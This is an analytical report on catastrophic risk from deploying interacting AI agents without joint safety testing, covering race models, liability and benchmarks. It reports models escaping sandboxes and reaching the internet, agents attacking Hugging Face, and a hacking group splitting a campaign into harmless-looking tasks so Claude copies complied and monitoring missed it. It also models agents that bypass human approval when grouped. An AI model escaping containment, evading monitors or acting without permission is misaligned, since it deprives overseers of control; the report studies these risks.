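# Whether rapid commercial deployment of AI agents without multi-agent safety analysis could cause a catastrophe

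## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human direction. A coding agent fixing a bug will read the program, edit it, run it, read the error messages and try again, and a person may look only at the result. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model. The deployer is whoever puts it to work, which may be the same company, another company or a private user. Companies are now releasing agents into software projects, markets and computer networks where other agents already operate. Some researchers argue that competition pushes companies to release agents before anyone has studied how they behave together, and that a failure arising from their interactions could grow into a catastrophe. Others expect such failures to stay small, expect people to correct them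 in time, or worry more about the faults of single agents.

### How agents meet

A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. The simplest way for agents to interact is by message, as when one agent gives another a subtask or asks it for a price. Many agents run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that when these agents exchange messages, one model's output becomes the next model's input, so a small error can grow as it passes from model to model.

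Agents can also affect each other without communicating. When two coding agents work on the same program, one can rewrite a function that the other's work depends on. In a market, one agent's purchase moves the price that the others respond to. On shared infrastructure such as servers, payment systems and roads, each agent takes up capacity that others need. Agents that run on the same model may also fail at the same time because they share its faults, even if they never interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count these correlated failures among the risks of groups of agents.

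Hammond and colleagues use the word "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A single principal may run a team of agents because parts of a job have to happen at the same time, the whole job is too much for one agent, or the others can carry on when one breaks down. That principal writes all the instructions and can test the whole team before using it. No single principal can do that for two self-driving cars from different makers that meet at a junction, or for a shopping agent and a sales agent that meet once, over one purchase. Their developers may never have trained them together, so each agent has to rely on earlier experience to deal with the other. Even agents that serve their principals faithfully can end up in conflict where the principals' interests diverge. The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles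 and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, concerns agents with different principals. The foundation believes current frameworks for governance and risk management are not equipped for them.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition and revenue reward companies for releasing agents early.
2. Companies test agents mostly one at a time.
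3. Groups of agents fail in ways that such tests miss.
4. Some of these failures could reach catastrophic size before anyone stops them.

The premise that companies will release agents early rests partly on competition and partly on who bears the consequences. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, warn that the pressure to deploy before competitors makes companies more likely to overlook testing. When two companies' agents cause damage between them, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in either release, which economists call an externality. A company that studied how its agent behaves among other companies' agents would pay the full cost of the study but share the benefit with its rivals. Hammond and colleagues see many of these risks as collective action problems for similar reasons, and they expect private companies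 to do too little about them unless they agree on common rules.

The same report states that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, and that its contributors knew of no security tests of leading models that went beyond individual systems. This describes practice in February 2025, and a few new test programmes could make it false, so it needs checking against what developers have published since.

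The claim depends partly on whether groups of agents fail in ways that single-agent tests miss. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), no one can predict from single-agent tests how agents will collude (cooperate against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties), pass failures along a chain, or leak information to one another. Bisconti and colleagues define an emergent systemic risk as a property of a group that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, that comes from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the whole system less safe, less reliable or less accountable. Their definition does not show that such risks exist, and they call their taxonomy preliminary and leave the experiments for later. The argument needs only that the tests companies actually run miss these failures, which is a weaker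 claim than that no single-agent test could predict them. A tester might catch some of them without assembling a group, by feeding one agent the kind of messages that other agents send.

The premise that the harm would be catastrophic has the least support. Hammond and colleagues write that capable agents, each faithful to its principal, could in principle produce disasters of any magnitude. But when they discuss the literature on catastrophic and existential risk, they say their own aim is to give more concrete examples on a more modest scale. Their work therefore doesn't provide grounds for expecting a catastrophe rather than a great many damaging failures.

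### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Legislators chose the threshold for the number of victims, and an earlier analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly gives it as more than 100 people.

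The numbers are only half of the definition. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

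This fits failures between agents badly. Suppose thousands of trading agents, each placing lawful orders within its instructions, drove a market down and wiped out several billion dollars. On a plain reading, the statute would not cover the event, because no model did any of the listed things. Nor would it cover harm that built up through many small incidents. The California figures are still a useful measure of size, so this report uses them to define "catastrophe" and leaves out the list of conduct.

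A lasting loss of human control is another kind of catastrophe. People would permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down the systems they depend on. The California statute treats a model's escape from control as one possible cause of measurable deaths or damage. In this other kind of catastrophe, the loss of control is itself the harm, and it could happen without any single incident. A failure that destroyed $2 billion of property and took a month to repair would exceed California's damage threshold but leave human control intact.

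### Possible, or likely enough to wait

Some people who make this argument claim only that rapid commercial deployment of AI agents without multi-agent safety analysis could cause a catastrophe. This is the weak reading. Others make the stronger claim that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify delaying the release of agents until someone has done the analysis. A multi-agent safety analysis uses joint tests, simulation or a systematic search for hazards to find out what goes wrong when agents interact.

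The strong reading involves a comparison, and a little algebra shows what goes into it. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if companies release agents without the analysis, *q* the probability if they wait and do it, *H* the harm, and *C* the cost of waiting, including what users lose by going without the agents. On a simple reckoning of expected costs, delay is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

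If *H* is California's $1 billion and the analysis lowers the probability by one percentage point, the expected saving is $10 million. That is roughly a week's revenue for a company just above the statute's threshold for a large developer ($500 million a year), and it would not justify much of a delay. If *H* is instead a lasting loss of control, even a tiny difference between *p* and *q* would justify a long delay, but the case then depends entirely on a tiny number that nobody has measured. The difference also depends on how good the analysis is. If joint tests would not find the dangerous failures, *p* and *q* are nearly equal and waiting achieves almost nothing, however high *p* is.

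Objections therefore affect the two readings differently. The fact that no such catastrophe has happened so far is a reason to lower *p*, but it doesn't rule one out. The same is true of the reply that people usually catch failures while they are small. Someone who thinks that single agents are the greater danger can accept any value of *p* and still say that the time and money should go into a different kind of safety work. The weak reading is very hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that something always stops these failures before they cause a catastrophe, but it also supports very few recommendations.

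*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an optimistic view and a pessimistic view, and does not predict which is right. On the optimistic view, people will manage powerful AI systems by ordinary coordination, much as governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer. The precedents for the pessimistic view are the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 and the First World War. Critch and Krueger make the value judgement that it is wise to work out in technical detail what many people delegating to many AI systems would involve, before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. A person can accept this argument for preparation without accepting delay.

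### Where the argument comes from

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that a system can fail badly even when each of its faults is trivial in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, he was interested in two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, separate failures can combine in ways that nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have prompt and major effects on each other, so operators have too little time to understand what is going wrong. A system with both properties is prone to accidents by its nature, so Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare. At Three Mile Island, four faults were affecting the plant within thirteen seconds: the main pumps of a cooling circuit stopped, the emergency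 pumps ran against valves that someone had shut during maintenance two days before, a relief valve stuck open, and an indicator light made it appear that the relief valve had closed.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, calls this theory pessimistic because it implies that a major accident is almost inevitable in some settings, whatever safety measures people take. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying organisations, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, that have avoided catastrophe in conditions where Perrow's theory would predict it. The two properties are therefore better treated as warning signs than as a forecast of catastrophe.

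Bianchi and colleagues applied the scheme to AI in 2023. They classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They did not assume any fatal risks soon, but they expected the coupling to tighten. One of their remedies was a screen asking the user to confirm an action before the system takes it, which restores some slack. Agents remove that slack because they are designed to act without asking.

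Critch and Krueger observed that most safety research dealt with one person delegating to one AI system. They argued that this situation would not last and that there would be many agents, because outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful system, its creators would have reason to sell copies, and other groups would reproduce its abilities. In one of their scenarios, one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm as open source, and the system acquires the missing ability from that algorithm. Responsibility can then be unclear, since neither group built the dangerous combination. They measured disaster by human extinction because people can agree on what it means, and in 2020 they held that the AI systems then in use posed no risk on that scale.

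Hammond and colleagues organized these concerns into a taxonomy of three ways a group of agents can fail, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe conventions, but not on the same road.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate where they should. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that the agents could have improved on for at least one of them without making another worse off. A war fits this description, and so does an exhausted fishery.
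- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high.

They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at anticipating one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' goals.

Seven risk factors can bring these failures about:

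- *information asymmetries*, where one agent has information that another lacks;
- *network effects*, where a small change in some agents or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- *selection pressures*, where training or customers' choices favour agents that behave badly;
- *destabilising dynamics*, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
- *commitment and trust*, where agents cannot make believable promises, or can make threats that are all too believable;
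- *emergent agency*, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- *multi-agent security*, meaning the new openings for attack that arise when agents are connected.

Other researchers have taken up the scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from many publications, has an entry with the same three failure modes and factors. Its spread suggests that researchers find the vocabulary useful, but is not evidence that the failures occur. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the majority of these risks had "not yet emerged". They said that groups of advanced agents were still rare, that many of those that existed worked in closely controlled places such as automated warehouses, and that some of the dynamics, including emergent agency, were hard to test even in toy settings.

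## Why companies release agents before studying how they interact

A company can have two reasons to skip joint testing, which checks how its agents behave among other companies' agents. One is a race, in which every company would prefer that all of them test, but each fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't. The other is an externality, in which other people bear most of the harm, so the companies would skip the tests even if they could all agree to do them. An agreement between companies would end the race but not the externality, which calls for a law requiring tests or a way to make companies pay for the damage.

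### A worked example with two firms

In a hypothetical market with illustrative numbers, two firms share sales worth 100. If they release their agents at the same time, each takes 50. If one releases early while the other stops to test, the early firm takes 70 and the other 30. An untested release causes an expected harm of 40. The firm that released the agent bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest. Joint testing costs each firm 5 and removes the danger.

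If both firms test, each ends up with 50 − 5 = 45. If neither does, each has 50 − 40*s*. A firm that skips the tests while its rival does them has 70 − 40*s*, and the rival has 30 − 5 = 25. With *s* at 0.3, the results are these:

| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A 45, B 45 | A 25, B 58 |
| **Firm A skips** | A 58, B 25 | A 38, B 38 |

Firm A does better by skipping the safety analysis, whatever Firm B does. If B does the analysis, A gets 58 by skipping it and 45 by doing it. If B skips it, A gets 38 by skipping it too and 25 by doing it. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms skip the analysis and get 38 each, when they could have had 45 each by both doing it.

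How the firms behave depends on *s*.

- **Below 0.125**, a firm's share of the harm is less than the 5 that testing costs, and both firms prefer that neither tests. At 0.1, each has 46 without the tests and 45 with them.
- **Between 0.125 and 0.625**, the firms are in a race. Both would gain from an agreement to test, but each would gain even more by breaking it.
- **Above 0.625**, each firm tests unprompted. Skipping would save it 5 and win it 20 of the market, but its share of the harm is now more than 25.

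For everyone taken together, testing is worth it in all three ranges, because two tests cost 10 and prevent harm of 80.

The example assumes that testing removes all the danger. If it removed only half, both boundaries would double, to 0.25 and 1.25. Since *s* can't be more than 1, no firm would test unprompted, even if it paid for all the harm it caused. Companies that doubt joint tests work therefore have a commercial reason not to run them.

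### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster.

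A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

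1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity brings the risk for two teams down to zero and the risk for five teams down to 60 per cent.

Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ at 2 and *e* at 1, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind also takes fewer. AI companies publish benchmark scores with each new model, which puts them closer to the third and most dangerous case.

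Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

In this model, a disaster harms only the competing teams, and it is as bad for the winner as for its rivals. The teams still take too few precautions. Companies that could also pass the harm on to outsiders would have even less reason to be careful. However, the model has a single winner, while several companies sell agents side by side, and one that releases a month late loses some customers but not the whole market. The model shows how a race could lead careful people to take large risks, but it contains no data, so it can't show how strong the competitive pressure is.

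### Who pays when agents of different owners do damage

The share *s* is likely to be low for harm that arises between agents. Suppose one company's purchasing agent orders the wrong quantity, a second company's sales agent accepts the order and rearranges a factory's schedule, and a third company's delivery agent cancels a shipment to a hospital to make room. Each agent followed its instructions, and the harm would not have happened without all three, so each company can blame the other two or the developer of its agent's model.

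To resolve this, an investigator would need to know what messages each agent received and how it would have responded to different ones. Three companies hold the records, and each has a reason not to share them. Rerunning the agents may not settle the matter either, because a language model can respond differently to the same message.

If a court split the damages equally among the three companies, each would pay a third, and in the worked example they would still race. If the victims could prove their case only a third of the time, each company's expected share would fall to a ninth, and the companies would no longer even want an agreement.

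Even if investigators could always trace the cause of a catastrophe, the company responsible couldn't pay more than it has. Suppose the expected harm of 40 comes from a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 4,000, and the company's assets are 400. It can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so *s* can't be above 0.1 however good the courts are. For the same expected harm, a company has less to fear from liability when the harm is larger and rarer.

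Insurance could help if insurers charged less to companies that had done joint tests, because companies would then pay for the risk in advance. But insurers rely on only a few clients having accidents in any one year. If a thousand clients use the same model, one fault could cause a thousand claims in the same week. Insurers have good reason to exclude such losses, and where they do, premiums give companies no incentive to prevent them.

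*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which firms bear only part of the damage that a new technology may do. In the model, firms adopt the technology too early. The order in which sectors adopt it may also be wrong, because the sectors where it does the most harm to society can be the ones where adopters lose least. One example in the paper is disinformation that damages democracy but earns money for social media platforms.

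In their model, a tax equal to the expected damage that each firm passes on to others would correct the problem. With their illustrative parameters, if a disaster would cause annual damage of four times a sector's output and the firm would bear half of it, the initial tax is about 71 per cent of output. The tax is this high even though the probability that a disaster ever comes is only 20 per cent, because the damage could go on for many years. To set such a tax, a regulator would need to know the damage in each sector. Their cruder alternative is to ban the technology for a time in the sectors where it could do most harm, and they show that some such ban is always better than leaving firms alone. A ban also requires some idea of where the harm would fall, and nobody has good estimates for harm between agents.

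### The pressure in 2025 and 2026

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year before. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22 per cent.

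Thirty-seven per cent of respondents said that AI had increased their organisation's operating profit at all, much the same as in 2025. So large companies are expanding their use of agents faster than they can show a return. They may fear falling behind, or they may be investing patiently in something that pays off later, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations. Eighty per cent of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, so managers have some grounds for patience.

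These figures also provide little evidence of how often agents with different owners interact. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where a single company may well control all the agents. The survey listed fifteen risks that organisations might be working to reduce, including inaccuracy, unauthorised actions and two kinds of cyberattack, but none concerned interactions between a company's agents and those of other owners.

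Developers face pressure from investors as well as from rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which calls it the largest listing in history. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Anthropic's October prospectus, which listed among the risks to investors that the company's safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The post also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June.

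Those two statements are better evidence of a race than general talk about competition, because they specify what a company loses by delaying and show that one company accepted that loss. In the worked example, a firm gives up market share to be careful only if it would bear most of the harm itself or cares about something other than profit.

Customers might also push companies to be careful, because an agent that makes expensive mistakes is hard to sell. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because of rising costs and unclear business value, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. In the McKinsey survey, the 6 per cent of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were much more likely to report work on preventing unauthorised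 or unintended actions. But customers pay for agents that are reliable for them. If a shopping agent gets its owner a bargain by flooding a seller's system with requests, the owner will still see it as a good product, so demand for reliability won't remove that kind of harm.

### Companies that slowed down

Two leading companies stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, which suggests that the race is weaker than the simplest models imply. In those models, no leading company stops unless the others do.

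OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has twice paused training after a model got around its restrictions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Since its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

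OpenAI did some multi-agent safety analysis after an incident gave it reason to, examining how its own agents might make contact with one another during training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published on 23 October, lists communication across isolated tasks among the things its red-teaming agents found. This analysis was narrower than studying how released agents behave among other companies' agents.

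On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic said it was acting before any harm occurred, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and that smaller research projects were continuing.

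It is hard to know how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule or can check the new one. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, to protect the model from theft. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

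There may be other motives too. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's view that a slowdown suits the developers financially because each new model costs far more than the one before. It also reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to hold back its competitors.

OpenAI's two pauses therefore came after a failure, and Anthropic's came before one, if its account is right. OpenAI's response gives some support to the view that companies will correct failures while they are small, since it stopped training after a minor incident in September. But all three pauses concerned training, and the companies' stated reasons were containment, theft and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend). In none of these accounts did a company hold back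 an agent to find out how it would behave among other companies' agents.

The companies' policy proposals also help explain why they release agents before doing this research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards on the same day as Amodei's essay, and Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding on every leading developer. A company that asks for a law to bind itself and its rivals is acting like the middle-range firms in the worked example, which would willingly test if their rivals had to. A firm content to let outsiders bear the harm would not want such a law unless it hurt its rivals more.

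Without a law, companies may not be able to agree to slow down together, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law in one country may not be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

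A company can be in a race over one danger while another is an externality, with most of the harm falling on other people. If a model escapes its developer's control, the developer bears a fairly large share of the harm, through the breach itself and the investigations that follow. If its agents interact badly with a thousand other agents and many strangers each lose a little, the developer may never hear of it. The leading companies' willingness to slow down to prevent escape and theft is therefore weak evidence that they would slow down to prevent harmful interactions between agents.

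### Whether waiting would reveal the harm

There is also an economic argument for early release. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms come to light only when people use a technology, so waiting teaches nothing about them.

His model has two periods. Suppose, for illustration, that agents bring a benefit of 1 in each period and, if they turn out to be harmful, also do damage of 4 in each. If there were nothing to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm was below 25 per cent. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the agents are harmful, and that people can withdraw them if they are. At a 35 per cent probability of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.4. But there is a 65 per cent chance that the agents prove harmless and bring a benefit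 of 1 in the second period. If benefits one period away count for nine-tenths as much, that chance is worth 0.585. This is more than the expected loss, so adoption is worthwhile even though the planner expects to lose by it in the first period.

If people can't withdraw the agents, the chance to learn from their use can justify either less or more adoption, depending on the planner's initial estimate of the probability of harm. At 20 per cent, a planner with nothing to learn would adopt the agents everywhere at once. A planner who can learn from use should limit adoption to about 69 per cent in the first period, to reduce the damage if the agents prove harmful. At 26 per cent, a planner with nothing to learn would not adopt them at all, but one who can learn should adopt them to about 47 per cent to find out whether they are harmful.

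Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion. In their main example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point could not give it up, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The best policy in this example is to spread adoption over about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and over almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

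Both papers accept that irreversible damage is a reason for caution, but they differ on how people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate whether many sectors use the technology or none do. Gans assumes that it arrives only with use, and faster the more people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman admit at the end of their paper that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, but might also increase the risk.

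Gans's assumption looks like the better one for harm between agents. He points out that laboratory research may reveal only a technology's direct effects and miss its equilibrium effects, which appear once people have changed their behaviour in response to it. Failures that arise when many companies' agents adapt to one another are equilibrium effects, so a company that studied its agent alone in a laboratory for a year would learn almost nothing about them.

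But Gans's argument also depends on people recognising harm when it happens, which is less likely when damage is hard to trace to one agent among several. If a supplier loses money because three companies' agents misread each other, it may blame a bad month. The companies then see no sign of harm, and in Gans's model that should make them more confident.

The size of the damage matters as well. In his two-period model, the chance to learn from use can never quite double the probability of harm that a planner should accept. If the possible damage is 100 times the benefit, the acceptable probability rises from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. Learning would be worth more over more periods, but it would be worth nothing if the first clear sign of harm were a lasting loss of control, because nobody could then act on what they had learned.

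In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that harms show up while people can still limit them. Small experiments work for failures that appear whenever two or three agents interact, but they will miss failures that appear only when tens of thousands of agents share a market or a network. To catch those, a company would have to simulate that many agents or watch for early signs as the number grows.

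## What is tested before release and what joint testing would add

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. Most of these tests cover one model working alone. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users. If the model will run agents, they also give it tools such as a web browser or an email account and watch how it uses them.

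Researchers have published many such standard tests, called benchmarks, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* catalogues 40 of them. In one, AgentHarm, testers ask an agent to carry out harmful tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed about half of them without anyone tricking it. In another, InjecAgent, testers hide instructions in the web pages and emails that an agent reads, and the attack worked on the older GPT-4 between 24 and 47 per cent of the time.

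The results are hard to interpret even for single agents. The survey compared how four benchmarks ranked the same twelve models. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), no better than random rankings would produce. The benchmarks cover three different dangers, so a model may resist one but not another. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe in general.

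Tests of several agents together are much rarer. Anderson (2026) reported in August, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that system cards contained only one multi-agent evaluation, apart from some basic tests of group capabilities in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That evaluation was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson doesn't list the cards he checked, and he works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on groups of agents. His count may also be out of date, because developers have released models since then, including two from Anthropic in November.

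Developers also do some work that their system cards don't cover. Anthropic, for example, has published experiments in which groups of agents share a program or search for security flaws. Neither these experiments nor OpenAI's security review of its training environment tested how a product behaves among other companies' agents.

Deployers carry out their own checks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, draws on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. As of mid-2026, these organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks, and if one passed a query to another, it did so once, with the full context, and didn't start a conversation. Many of the more ambitious agents remained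 experimental because risk assessors wouldn't approve behaviour they couldn't predict.

This selection of firms was not representative, but it suggests that companies concerned about regulators and their reputations are more cautious than the argument assumes. Private users have no risk department, and some now send general-purpose agents to deal with companies' customer services.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

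In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber-espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude. Copies that would have refused the whole job accepted their pieces because each piece looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign for the same reason. No agent had to malfunction, and a test of whether Claude refuses to hack would not have revealed the weakness.

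A group of agents can therefore carry out harmful work even if every member refuses harmful requests. A tester could have found this gap with a single copy by giving it the pieces of the work in turn, as long as someone then examined what the pieces added up to.

Groups of agents don't always have more dangerous abilities than their members. Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm of agents with independent agents that each searched a different section of code for security flaws. After adjusting for how much text the agents processed, the two groups found similar numbers of flaws. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can tell the others what to look for. That is plausible, but the experiment is a reason to test whether a group adds dangerous abilities, and how much.

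### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A corrigible agent accepts human correction, including being switched off. Many safety plans rely on this property, so it matters whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. One mathematical treatment of this question starts from the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017).

The agent can take an action at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much the person values the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a person who knows the true value will approve the action if it is worth 10 and block it if it is worth −8, so the agent defers to the person.

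People make mistakes, though, and an agent that is confident enough may prefer not to risk one. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out where the boundary lies. Let the agent's estimate of the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the person is. The agent prefers to wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

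With σ and β both at 1, it waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

The paper then adds a second agent with the same human overseer. If the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone also wait together, and this holds for any number of agents. But a small departure from that condition can break the result. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, so it waits when it is alone. If the action is worth an extra 0.15 whenever the other agent also acts, an agent that expects the other to act will value its own action at 0.55 and act without asking.

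Their main example has two agents that each control one advertising campaign, with one marketing manager over both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, they split the budget 40/60. When the other agent is switched off, each prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. When both are on, they expect the following (Agent 1's figure comes first):

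| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching whatever Agent 2 does, and given that, Agent 2 does better by launching too. Each launches in case the manager would otherwise run only the other agent's campaign, which it considers bad. They end up with −0.10 and 0.10, although both expected about 0.4 if both waited.

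The result depends on several assumptions. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate, their estimates are fixed, and each knows what the other believes. They also decide whether to ask permission by calculating expected payoffs, which agents built on language models may not do. The margins in the example are thin. The problem also comes from the manager's mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never leave an agent worse off in this model. The mathematics disproves the general rule that safe agents make a safe group, but it can't show how often real groups break the rule.

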